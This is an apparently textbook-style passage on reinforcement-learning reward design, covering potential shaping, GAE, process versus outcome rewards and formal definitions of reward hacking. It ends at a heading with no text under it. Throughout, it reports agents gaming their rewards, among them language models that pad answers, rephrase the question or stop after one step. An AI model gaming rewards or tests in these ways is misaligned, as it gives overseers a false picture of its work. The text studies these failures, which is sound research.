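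A good potential for this purpose is therefore a good baseline, such as the policy's expected return from each state, whereas a large bonus for apparent progress can be a bad baseline. Potential shaping has no effect in group methods that add up all of an answer's rewards before comparing answers. It lowers each answer's total by the potential of the prompt, which is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the group's mean cancels it.

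If the designer forgot to set the final potential to zero, the agent would keep what it had earned, and the total reward would be A plus B. The expected gradient at the start would then be about 52 times that of A alone, but only because breaking the theorem's condition changed the objective. The change is harmless here because A and B both favour ten right actions, but Grześ's example with two exits shows that such a change can do harm.

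### Crediting each action over a shorter horizon

Shaping can also make a larger difference if the algorithm doesn't use full returns. The standard method for shortening the horizon is generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed and which PPO usually relies on. It starts with the critic's one-step prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

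This compares the critic's estimate before the action with the reward received plus the estimate afterwards. If the critic is exactly right about the current policy, $\delta_t$ equals the action's advantage on average. GAE adds up the present error and later ones, giving less weight to those further in the future:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel and leave the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, each action gets credit only for its own $\delta_t$. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ rely partly on the critic and partly on observed rewards. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* gives the recursion $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$, which lets the trainer compute these sums backwards through the episode.

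Schulman and colleagues describe GAE as shaping with the critic as the potential, followed by a steeper discount. The steeper discount breaks the exact cancellation that made shaping a mere baseline. To see the effect, put the potential of 0.1 per right action in place of the critic under reward A. At the start of training, with $\gamma = 1$, the expected gradient for step $t$ is

$$\frac{1 - \lambda^{10-t}}{40} + \frac{\lambda^{10-t}}{2048}$$

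| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0096 | 0.025 |
| Step 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0060 | 0.025 |
| Step 9 | 0.0005 | 0.0017 | 0.025 |
| Step 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the first nine logits get exactly the same gradient as under B, because the algorithm no longer counts the final deduction against them. The tenth step gains nothing, because the deduction comes immediately after it.

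The larger gradients are biased, and they help only because the potential correctly identifies the right actions. A potential of 0.1 for each wrong action would still give the correct average update with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 0$ it would teach the agent nine wrong actions. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, because more data reduces noise but can't remove bias. They also found that the best $\lambda$ is usually much lower than the best $\gamma$. They reason that a $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is wrong, whereas a $\gamma$ below 1 causes it even with a perfect critic if the aim is the undiscounted return.

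With a perfect critic of the current policy, $\lambda = 0$ removes noise without adding bias. The estimate for the first logit of the ten-step task is then exactly 1/2048 in every episode. If the same critic is used only as a baseline, it takes 1,022 episodes for this logit's signal to equal its noise. But the critic must be trained on the same episodes as the policy, and until the agent has succeeded once, the critic has no evidence about which actions are right. GAE is more useful in tasks with frequent rewards, such as those Schulman and colleagues tested it on. Their simulated two-legged robots learned to run from the equivalent of one or two weeks of real-time experience.

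### Measuring how good an action was

For a short horizon to help, the per-step reward has to reflect the quality of the action. The ideal potential is $V^*(s)$, the best achievable expected return from each state. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show that with this potential, the expected shaped reward for an action is

$$Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. The best action scores zero and every other action scores below zero, so the agent can recognise a mistake immediately. Under reward A, the first wrong action in an episode would cost 1 and all others would earn 0. If each action got credit only for its own reward, the first logit's expected gradient would be 1/4, which is 512 times as large as under A.

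$V^*$ is usually unknown when reinforcement learning is needed, so practical methods estimate something else. In language-model training, a process reward model scores each step of an answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential early work described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used human labels for individual reasoning steps. Later methods replaced these labels by sampling many completions of a partial answer and counting how many reach the right result.

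The share of correct completions after a step estimates the step's Q-value. Subtracting the share before the step gives its advantage, or how much progress the step made. Suppose a model solves a problem 90% of the time, and its first step only restates the question. The step has a Q-value of 0.9 but an advantage of zero. If Q-values were used as rewards, ten restatements would earn a total of 9, while solving the problem in one step would earn 1.

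*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that this difference matters in general. If the per-step rewards are the advantages of any fixed policy $\mu$, good or bad, the policy that maximises their sum also maximises the original reward. This follows from a standard identity:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising $J(\pi)$. Maximising the sum of Q-values doesn't guarantee the best return. In a task constructed in the same work, the policy that maximises this sum falls short of the best possible return by at least a third of the maximum reward.

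The result about advantages is a case of the potential-shaping theorem, because an advantage under $\mu$ is the expected value of the original reward plus a shaping reward whose potential is $\mu$'s expected return. As with other potential-based shaping, if an algorithm adds up all the later advantages for each action, the average update is the same as with the outcome reward alone. The advantages speed up learning only if the algorithm gives each action's own advantage extra weight.

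### Progress under a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, designed a method that does this. Until then, automatically labelled process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2%. Their update multiplies the score of each step by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is a second policy called the prover, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward. $Q^\pi$ comes from the final outcome. The added term includes only the progress made by the current step, so later steps can't cancel it.

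If the prover is the policy itself, the method gains nothing. Subtracting $V^\pi$ from $Q^\pi$ doesn't change the average update, so adding the prover's term only makes that update $1 + \alpha$ times as large. The prover therefore has to be a different policy, but not a very weak or very strong one. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, even after a bad step, so in both cases the success rate barely changes between good steps and bad ones.

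A strong prover isn't a problem in every task. Suppose a prover for the ten-step task is right with probability $q$ at each step. Under reward A, its progress reward gives the first logit an expected gradient of $q^9/4$. That is 1/2048 when $q$ is 0.5, about 200 times larger when $q$ is 0.9, and 1/4 for a perfect prover. A perfect prover is best here because no prover can recover from a mistake under reward A. In a mathematics problem, a strong model can often notice an error and correct it, so the error barely lowers its chance of success.

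The policy itself, given several attempts, is a convenient prover. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the best of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. With $K = 4$, a step that raises $p$ from 5% to 10% raises the prover's success rate from 19% to 34%, about three times the policy's own gain. A step that raises $p$ from 90% to 95% hardly changes the prover's rate, which is already 99.99%. In an idealised setting, Setlur and colleagues prove that a prover helps more when its advantages vary more between the policy's likely actions, provided those advantages don't conflict too much with the policy's own. Razin and colleagues similarly find that a reward has to separate likely outputs for the policy to learn quickly.

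Setlur and colleagues trained networks called process advantage verifiers to predict a prover's progress, then used them to train Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Accuracy was over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the models needed about a sixth as many training samples to reach the same accuracy. The best prover for both sizes was the 2-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. Both trained models soon became stronger than this prover, so the larger one wasn't simply imitating a better model.

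The models trained with progress rewards also produced more varied answers. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model it came from, whereas the one trained with progress rewards solved more. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to progress rewards crediting good steps even in answers that end up wrong. When they instead rewarded steps with the Q-values of a strong prover, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

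Labelling one step with this method requires sampling many completions from the same point. A language model can restart from any partial answer, but a physical robot can't return to an earlier state at will. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a process reward for robots that doesn't need restarts. It also mentions an option for language models that needs less sampling, which is to train a reward model on outcomes alone and derive step scores from its log-probabilities.

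### When step labels add little information

Outcome labels may contain enough information even when step rewards make learning faster. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows how to recover step rewards from recorded episodes that have only a total reward. The method fits a per-step reward function so that its sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses it to fill in the missing rewards. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the completed data.

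In the ten-step task with the delayed sum of B, for example, each episode gives one linear equation with 11 unknowns (a contribution for each step and a constant). Eleven episodes with linearly independent equations are enough to work out the right action at every step. REINFORCE needs far more because it doesn't combine information from different episodes in this way.

In general, the estimated return of a policy has an error of at most roughly

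$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log |\mathcal R|}{n}}$$

for episodes of $H$ steps, $n$ recorded episodes and $|\mathcal R|$ candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes an action in some state and how often the recorded data do. If $C$ is small, collecting step labels reduces the amount of data needed by at most a power of $H$.

Coverage depends on what the state has to include. For the delayed sum, the state only needs to record the step number. If the recorded agent acted at random, it took each right action half the time, so $C$ for the best policy is 2. Under reward A, the state also has to record whether the agent has already made a mistake. A random agent gets all ten actions right only once in 1,024 episodes, so $C$ is 1,024. This is why the result doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound that Ren and Xie proved for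 rewards that require every step to succeed.

Language models have the same problem when each token counts as an action. The state is then the whole text so far, so covering every state means covering every complete answer, as the paper notes. The theorem also applies only to recorded data, so an agent that collects its own data could still benefit from step rewards because they lead it to better episodes.

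### Process and outcome rewards in recent training

Comparisons from 2026 give mixed results, partly because "process reward" means different things in different papers. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on grade-school maths problems. Their process reward was the share of an answer's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for answers with far too many steps. They also tested three mixtures of this reward and the outcome reward.

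| Reward | Accuracy | Answers with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | not measured |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | not measured |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% |

The process reward raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about the timing of rewards. The trainer averaged the step scores into one number for the whole answer, so every token still got the same credit. The new reward was instead graded and used the reference solution's intermediate steps. A graded reward can separate answers whose final results are all wrong, so the model can learn from more groups.

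The figures for valid reasoning come from only 45 questions, so 22% is 10 answers and 40% is 18. Even so, matching more of the expected calculations doesn't seem to guarantee a coherent argument. The process-only model also wrote much longer chains of reasoning, some with repeated steps. Palandye and colleagues suggest that a conflict between the two rewards might explain the low accuracy of the mixture with 10% process reward, but with only one result per setting, chance might also explain it.

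*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports a clearer success with agents that analyse data. Agents trained with process rewards scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two tests of data analysis, and beat those trained with outcome rewards on both. With outcome rewards alone, the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising, whereas with process rewards entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The share of problems solved at least once in three attempts rose only with process rewards.

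In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a fixed weight on the process reward made a video-editing agent worse at finishing its work. After about 30 updates, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before delivering a result. It hit the length limit in 44.1% of attempts, against 0.3% for an agent trained only on outcomes. Reducing the weight to zero during training largely solved the problem, but the average score on the first three types of task was then 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 for outcome rewards alone.

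*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which answers became too short. Training with a process reward model trained on step labels led to reward hacking in every model tested, even with an added reward for correct final answers. One kind of process reward model, trained without step labels, gave a score of 0.99 to an answer that explained how to begin solving $|2n-7| = 3$ and then stopped. The step was correct, so a reward for correctness would not penalise it. A reward for progress would have been close to zero, because a capable model can solve this equation just as easily without the introduction.

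These failures come more from what the scores measure than from when the rewards arrive. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that process reward models can be biased or badly calibrated because they are learned, whereas a reliable check of the final answer is hard to game. It argues for combining step scores with the outcome check. The fixed-weight results show that adding the two isn't always enough.

### What baselines and normalisation still add

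Per-step rewards leave less noise for a baseline to remove, provided each action gets credit only for its own reward. If each action gets credit for the whole return, a baseline can still remove most of the noise, as it did under reward B.

A baseline is still useful when the advantages come from another policy, the prover, because they average to zero under the prover's choices but not under those of the policy in training. With $V^*$ as the potential under reward A, a right first action gets 0 and a wrong one gets −1, so an untrained policy averages −1/2. With no baseline, the gradient estimate is 0 after a right action and 1/2 after a wrong one. Subtracting the average reward makes the estimate 1/4 in both cases, which removes the noise.

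Normalisation puts step scores and outcome rewards on a common scale. But as with graded and combined rewards, it also cancels any weight applied beforehand, such as $\alpha$, and magnifies scoring errors when all the steps are about equally good.

Neither subtracting a baseline nor dividing by a common number can correct a per-step reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to every correct step, and a problem takes five steps to solve. A five-step answer earns 4.5, and one padded to ten correct steps earns 9. Subtracting a baseline of 6.75 from both totals gives −2.25 and +2.25, and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and +1, so training still favours padding. Subtracting 0.9 from every step's score would remove this incentive by changing the objective, but it would also penalise any useful step that scored below 0.9.

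## Why intended behaviour is hard to write down as a reward

A reward that an agent can increase by padding is badly designed. Designers make three kinds of mistake: they leave out something they care about, write a reward that ranks behaviours in the wrong order, or write one that ranks them correctly but gives the agent too little to learn from. They usually address the third problem by adding more rewards, which can introduce new ranking errors.

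### Omissions, wrong rankings and rewards that don't teach

An omission from a reward can stay hidden until conditions change. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose reward depends on the type of terrain it drives over, but whose designer never thought of lava. When the robot reaches lava, its terrain classifier gives a meaningless output, so the reward takes an arbitrary value and the robot may drive straight in. A designer who thinks of everything still has to assign each outcome a number. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, quote an earlier remark that this is hard to do for a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

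A reward that ranks outcomes wrongly causes harm when the agent learns well. For example, clipping Atari rewards made two pellets worth more than a ghost, so a better learner would collect more pellets and miss more ghosts.

A reward has to do more than rank policies correctly. Reward A from the ten-step task ranks the perfect policy first, but an untrained agent almost never earns that reward.

### A bicycle, a soccer player and a boat

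Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a reward for progress towards the goal but no matching penalty for riding away, so the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Suppose the loop is ten metres across and each metre of progress earns 1. A lap then earns 10 on the way towards the goal and loses nothing on the way back. With a penalty of 1 for each metre of retreat, a lap would earn zero. Shaping with a potential applies this penalty automatically, and Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that don't come from a potential.

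The soccer case has a similar cause. Goals are rare, so a designer adds a small reward for each touch of the ball. Nothing limits how often the player can collect it. The accumulated touch reward can therefore outweigh the reward for scoring (Brown University course slides, 2024). At 0.01 per touch and 1 per goal, a player who taps the ball 300 times on the spot earns 3, while one who scores twice with 40 touches earns 2.4.

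Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used similar hints without this problem. They bred a simulated soccer team by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies a population of programs and keeps those that score best. Getting near the ball could add at most a thousandth of a point to a team's score and kicking it at most a hundredth, whereas each goal was worth one point and a win 20 points more than a draw. Once a team could score goals, the hints hardly mattered. The team won one match, drew one and lost one at the 1998 RoboCup, and finished in the middle of the rankings. Their method scores a whole match at once, so the hints are easy to cap. An agent rewarded at every step would need some record of how much it had already earned from touching the ball.

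OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

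The boat's reward left out finishing, and it ranked behaviours wrongly because the boat could earn it repeatedly from events that were only supposed to happen along the way. DeepMind (2020) calls such behaviour specification gaming and attributes it to the misspecified task, not the learning algorithm. A reward for the finishing position alone would have removed the reason to circle, but an untrained agent might rarely have earned it.

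### Hackable pairs of rewards

All three stories compare the reward used in training with what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

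$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Let $J_1$ be the true reward and $J_2$ the proxy. The rewards are hackable if moving from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises $J_2$ but lowers $J_1$. If no such pair of policies exists, they are unhackable. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a disagreement.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. At worst, it ranks one of two equally good outcomes above the other. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms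 are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Proxies that are safe for deterministic policies can fail when policies are random. Suppose one policy has the robot clean the bedroom with probability 1/2 and otherwise do nothing, while another has it always clean the kitchen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen scores these policies 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

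Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. They call a reward trivial if all policies earn the same under it, and two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, as rewards A and C do because they differ only by a constant. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A non-trivial proxy is therefore hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies differently from the true reward.

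The reason is that expected return is linear in how often a policy does things. Write $F^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a)$$

Each reward therefore has one direction of steepest increase in the space of visit counts that policies can produce. If these directions differ for two rewards, moving in some direction increases one reward and decreases the other. A policy that gives every action some probability can move slightly in any direction in this space, so there is always a nearby policy that scores higher than it on one of these rewards and lower on the other.

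The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room to move in every direction. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable reward that is non-trivial and not equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The result guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the one a designer writes down may still be hackable.

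Even with a correct reward, an agent trained in a faulty simulator can learn unintended behaviour. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the corresponding failure as one policy scoring higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality, under the same reward. It shows that this failure is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Even for a finite set, a simulator that ranks policies differently from reality without causing this failure may not exist.

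### Disagreement on the ten-step task

Rewards A and B both put the perfect policy first, but they rank other policies in different orders.

| Policy | Expected return under A | Expected return under B |
|---|---|---|
| Always all ten right | 1 | 1 |
| Always exactly nine right | 0 | 0.9 |
| All ten right half the time, none otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each action right with probability 0.8, independently | 0.11 | 0.8 |

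B ranks the policy that always gets nine right above the one that gets everything right half the time and everything wrong otherwise. A ranks them the other way round, so A and B are hackable. The second policy has to remember how it began, which a policy with a separate logit for each step can't do. But a policy with separate logits can make each action right with probability 0.8, and A and B also rank that policy and the one that always gets nine right in opposite orders.

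This disagreement does no harm in the training described so far. Under B, the expected update raises all ten logits, so it also raises the chance of getting all ten right. An agent that follows these expected updates never moves to a policy that A ranks lower. The main objection to hackability as a measure of danger is that two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies oppositely, although training visits only a few policies. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. They also point out that it treats failing to reward a good policy the same as rewarding a bad one. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would fail to recognise a policy that solves climate change, but nobody expects the robot to find such a policy by accident.

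*Correlated Proxies* (2024) goes further and calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive". It adds that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. Training on an unrelated reward can also lower the true reward, but it would be odd to call that hacking.

Nobody can predict the path of training well enough to rely on it. Skalse and colleagues note that better optimisation often brings sudden changes in behaviour. In one example, a simulated cheetah learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. They also cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues built proxy rewards by hand for several environments, and training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

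A small change to the ten-step task makes the disagreement between A and B matter. Suppose the policy has a single logit, which sets the probability of choosing each of two fixed plans. One plan always gets nine actions right, and the other gets all ten right half the time and none otherwise. If the policy starts by choosing each plan equally often, training on B raises its expected return from 0.7 to 0.9 but lowers the success rate from 25% to zero. The rewards are the same as before, but the agent can no longer improve every step at once.

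Skalse and colleagues suggest softer versions of their definition. One would ignore disagreements that lower the true reward by less than $\varepsilon$, and another would weight each disagreement by the probability that it comes up in training. For now, they recommend treating a learned reward as a tool for producing a policy, and testing that policy separately before using it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

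So far we have assumed that the designer has a true reward in mind, but Abel and colleagues ask whether one always exists. They consider Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

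One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. The state records only the agent's position, so a reward that makes "always left" and "always up" equally good can't penalise a mixture of the two. A smaller case with the same structure as another of their examples shows why. An agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants two different colours, in either order. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards in the two rooms. The two acceptable policies together earn

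$$[r_1(\text{red}) + r_2(\text{blue})] + [r_1(\text{blue}) + r_2(\text{red})]$$

which is also the total for the two unacceptable policies, red-red and blue-blue. Both acceptable policies therefore can't earn more than both unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by adding the first colour to the state, so that the second room's reward can depend on it. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of an episode, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards for whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

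Reward A raises the same difficulty if the state contains only the step number. It ranks one deterministic policy first and the other 1,023 equally below it. A reward that depends only on the step and the action can't produce this ranking, because if one mistake lowers the return to the common level, a second must lower it further. Any reward of this form that favours the perfect policy must therefore give some failures lower returns than others, as B does.

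Making one policy the best is much easier than expressing a whole ranking. A reward of 1 for each action the policy would take, and 0 for any other, is enough. But to write this reward, the designer has to know the right action in every state, and a designer who knows that has little need for reinforcement learning.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. In another test, on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping, they wanted an agent that was extremely cautious near the fire. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for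 the fire led to slightly different behaviour, while Q-learning with the algorithm's reward quickly learned an acceptable policy.

The algorithm needs an exact model of the environment, which designers seldom have. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

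### Experts who design by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They also tested the consequences in a simple grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few steps as possible. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

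Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents avoided hunger during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, were between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared four algorithms on 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Agents trained on one reward scored 232,055 with Double DQN (DDQN) and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked this pair for its large gap, so some of the gap was luck. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a ninefold difference.

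The researchers describe such rewards as overfit to one algorithm or one set of training settings. The low correlations for different discount factors may also arise because changing the discount factor can change which policy a reward favours. Random variation lowers the correlations too, since each score is an average of only ten runs.

In the second part of the study, 30 experts each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of their final rewards favoured a policy as good as the best one, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore failed to encode the task for that layout.

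Most of these failures came from the natural approach of judging how good each state is and assigning numbers accordingly. Of the experts, 83% did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. The order looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, earning 0.3 at each step.

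Another expert's reward gave the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. It worked when food and water were close together, but not when they were far apart. After a nine-step walk to the food, the agent has only about a 39% chance of still not being thirsty, so the extra 0.5 per step it can earn there no longer makes up for leaving the water.

Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layout, 15 (68%) had overfit it. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if one the expert had tried earlier did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test finds overfitting easily, because any of several earlier rewards can beat the final one with any of the three algorithms. Some of the gaps were still enormous. One expert's early reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, while the final choice scored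 1,031. Each of the four numbers in the final reward was also 50 to 150 times larger than in the early one, so scale may explain much of the gap. Normalisation could help with a problem of scale, but not with a reward that earns an agent more for staying in the water than for leaving it.

All the algorithms available to the experts could learn from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of the experts added other rewards to guide the agent. In the tests with different algorithms, the plain reward was the best of all 107 for both PPO and A2C.

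### The best reward for a limited agent

These results might suggest that designers should always train on the true objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, argue that this is often wrong for agents with limited abilities. They separate the designer's objective reward, $R_O$, from the reward $R$ that the agent receives. The optimal reward problem is to choose

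$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{return under } R_O \;\big|\; \text{the agent pursues } R\big]$$

For an agent with unlimited time and a perfect model of the world, $R_O$ itself is a solution. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or whose model is wrong, may earn more of $R_O$ by pursuing a different reward.

In Sorg and colleagues' main example, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Each time it eats a worm, a new one appears in one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. A bird that plans only a step or two ahead can't take account of a worm at the far end of a corridor, so a reward for eating gives it no reason to go there. They used policy gradient to adjust the bird's reward during its lifetime so that it ate more worms. In one version, the reward could depend on how recently the bird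 had been in a place, which can encourage it to try a different corridor. Birds with little planning improved a lot, while a bird that planned six steps ahead did equally well with the original reward.

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy unchanged, but a solution to the optimal reward problem may change it. Sorg and colleagues find that the best reward for a limited agent often leads to behaviour that the objective reward would never produce in the long run. A reward is therefore not faulty just because it differs from the objective reward.

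Suppose an agent learning the ten-step task is limited to 2,000 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.1 and A as the objective. If every update equals its expected value, an agent trained on A succeeds about 0.2% of the time by the end of training, and one trained on B about 52%. B is therefore by far the better reward for this agent, even though it is hackable with respect to A. But choosing between them requires a way to measure success under A, so the optimal reward problem assumes that the designer can already state the goal.

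### Stating the goal and teaching the steps

Abel and colleagues say a reward can both define the task and leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn. Terminal rewards suit the first role because the designer only has to recognise success. Booth and colleagues quote a standard textbook's advice that a reward should communicate what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. Recognising success can still be difficult. Weng and colleagues point out that for writing or advice, someone first has to decide what counts as success for each prompt. A terminal reward also doesn't account for damage the agent causes along the way unless the designer includes it.

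An agent learns faster from per-step rewards, but the designer has to make more judgements, and each can be wrong. To write B, the designer has to know the right action at all ten steps. A designer who judges each step correctly 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. If even one step is wrong, the best policy under B always fails under A.

Suppose B rewards the wrong action at one step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and expected updates, the success rate first rises, because nine of the ten logits move the right way, and peaks at about 3.9% after some 1,300 episodes. It then falls to about 1% by episode 10,000 and continues towards zero, while the return under the faulty reward keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in experiments with both learned and handwritten rewards, where the true reward rises at first and then collapses.

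Even this faulty reward can save time if the designer stops using it early enough. If the designer switches to A when the success rate peaks, the agent reaches 50% success after about 500 more episodes, or 1,800 in all. An agent trained on A from the start needs roughly 5,800. The designer has to measure success separately to find the peak, because the step rewards don't change when the success rate begins to fall.

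## How trained models exploit imperfect rewards

In the ten-step task with one faulty step reward, the success rate fell gradually, so a designer who measured it separately had time to stop training. Other systems can fail much more abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained agents on each. Under five of the proxies, the true reward dropped as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

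In one traffic task, the true aim was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and a tenth is waiting to join. If the nine slow to 25 metres per second to let it in, the average speed is about 25. If the tenth car stays stopped on the ramp and the others keep driving at 30, the average is 27, but the stopped car never arrives. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car.

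In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so checking the correlation beforehand would have given little warning. Greater ability didn't always do harm, though. In the Atari game, agents earned reward for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more of the game's real points because they steered better. Some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

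### Passing the tests without solving the problem

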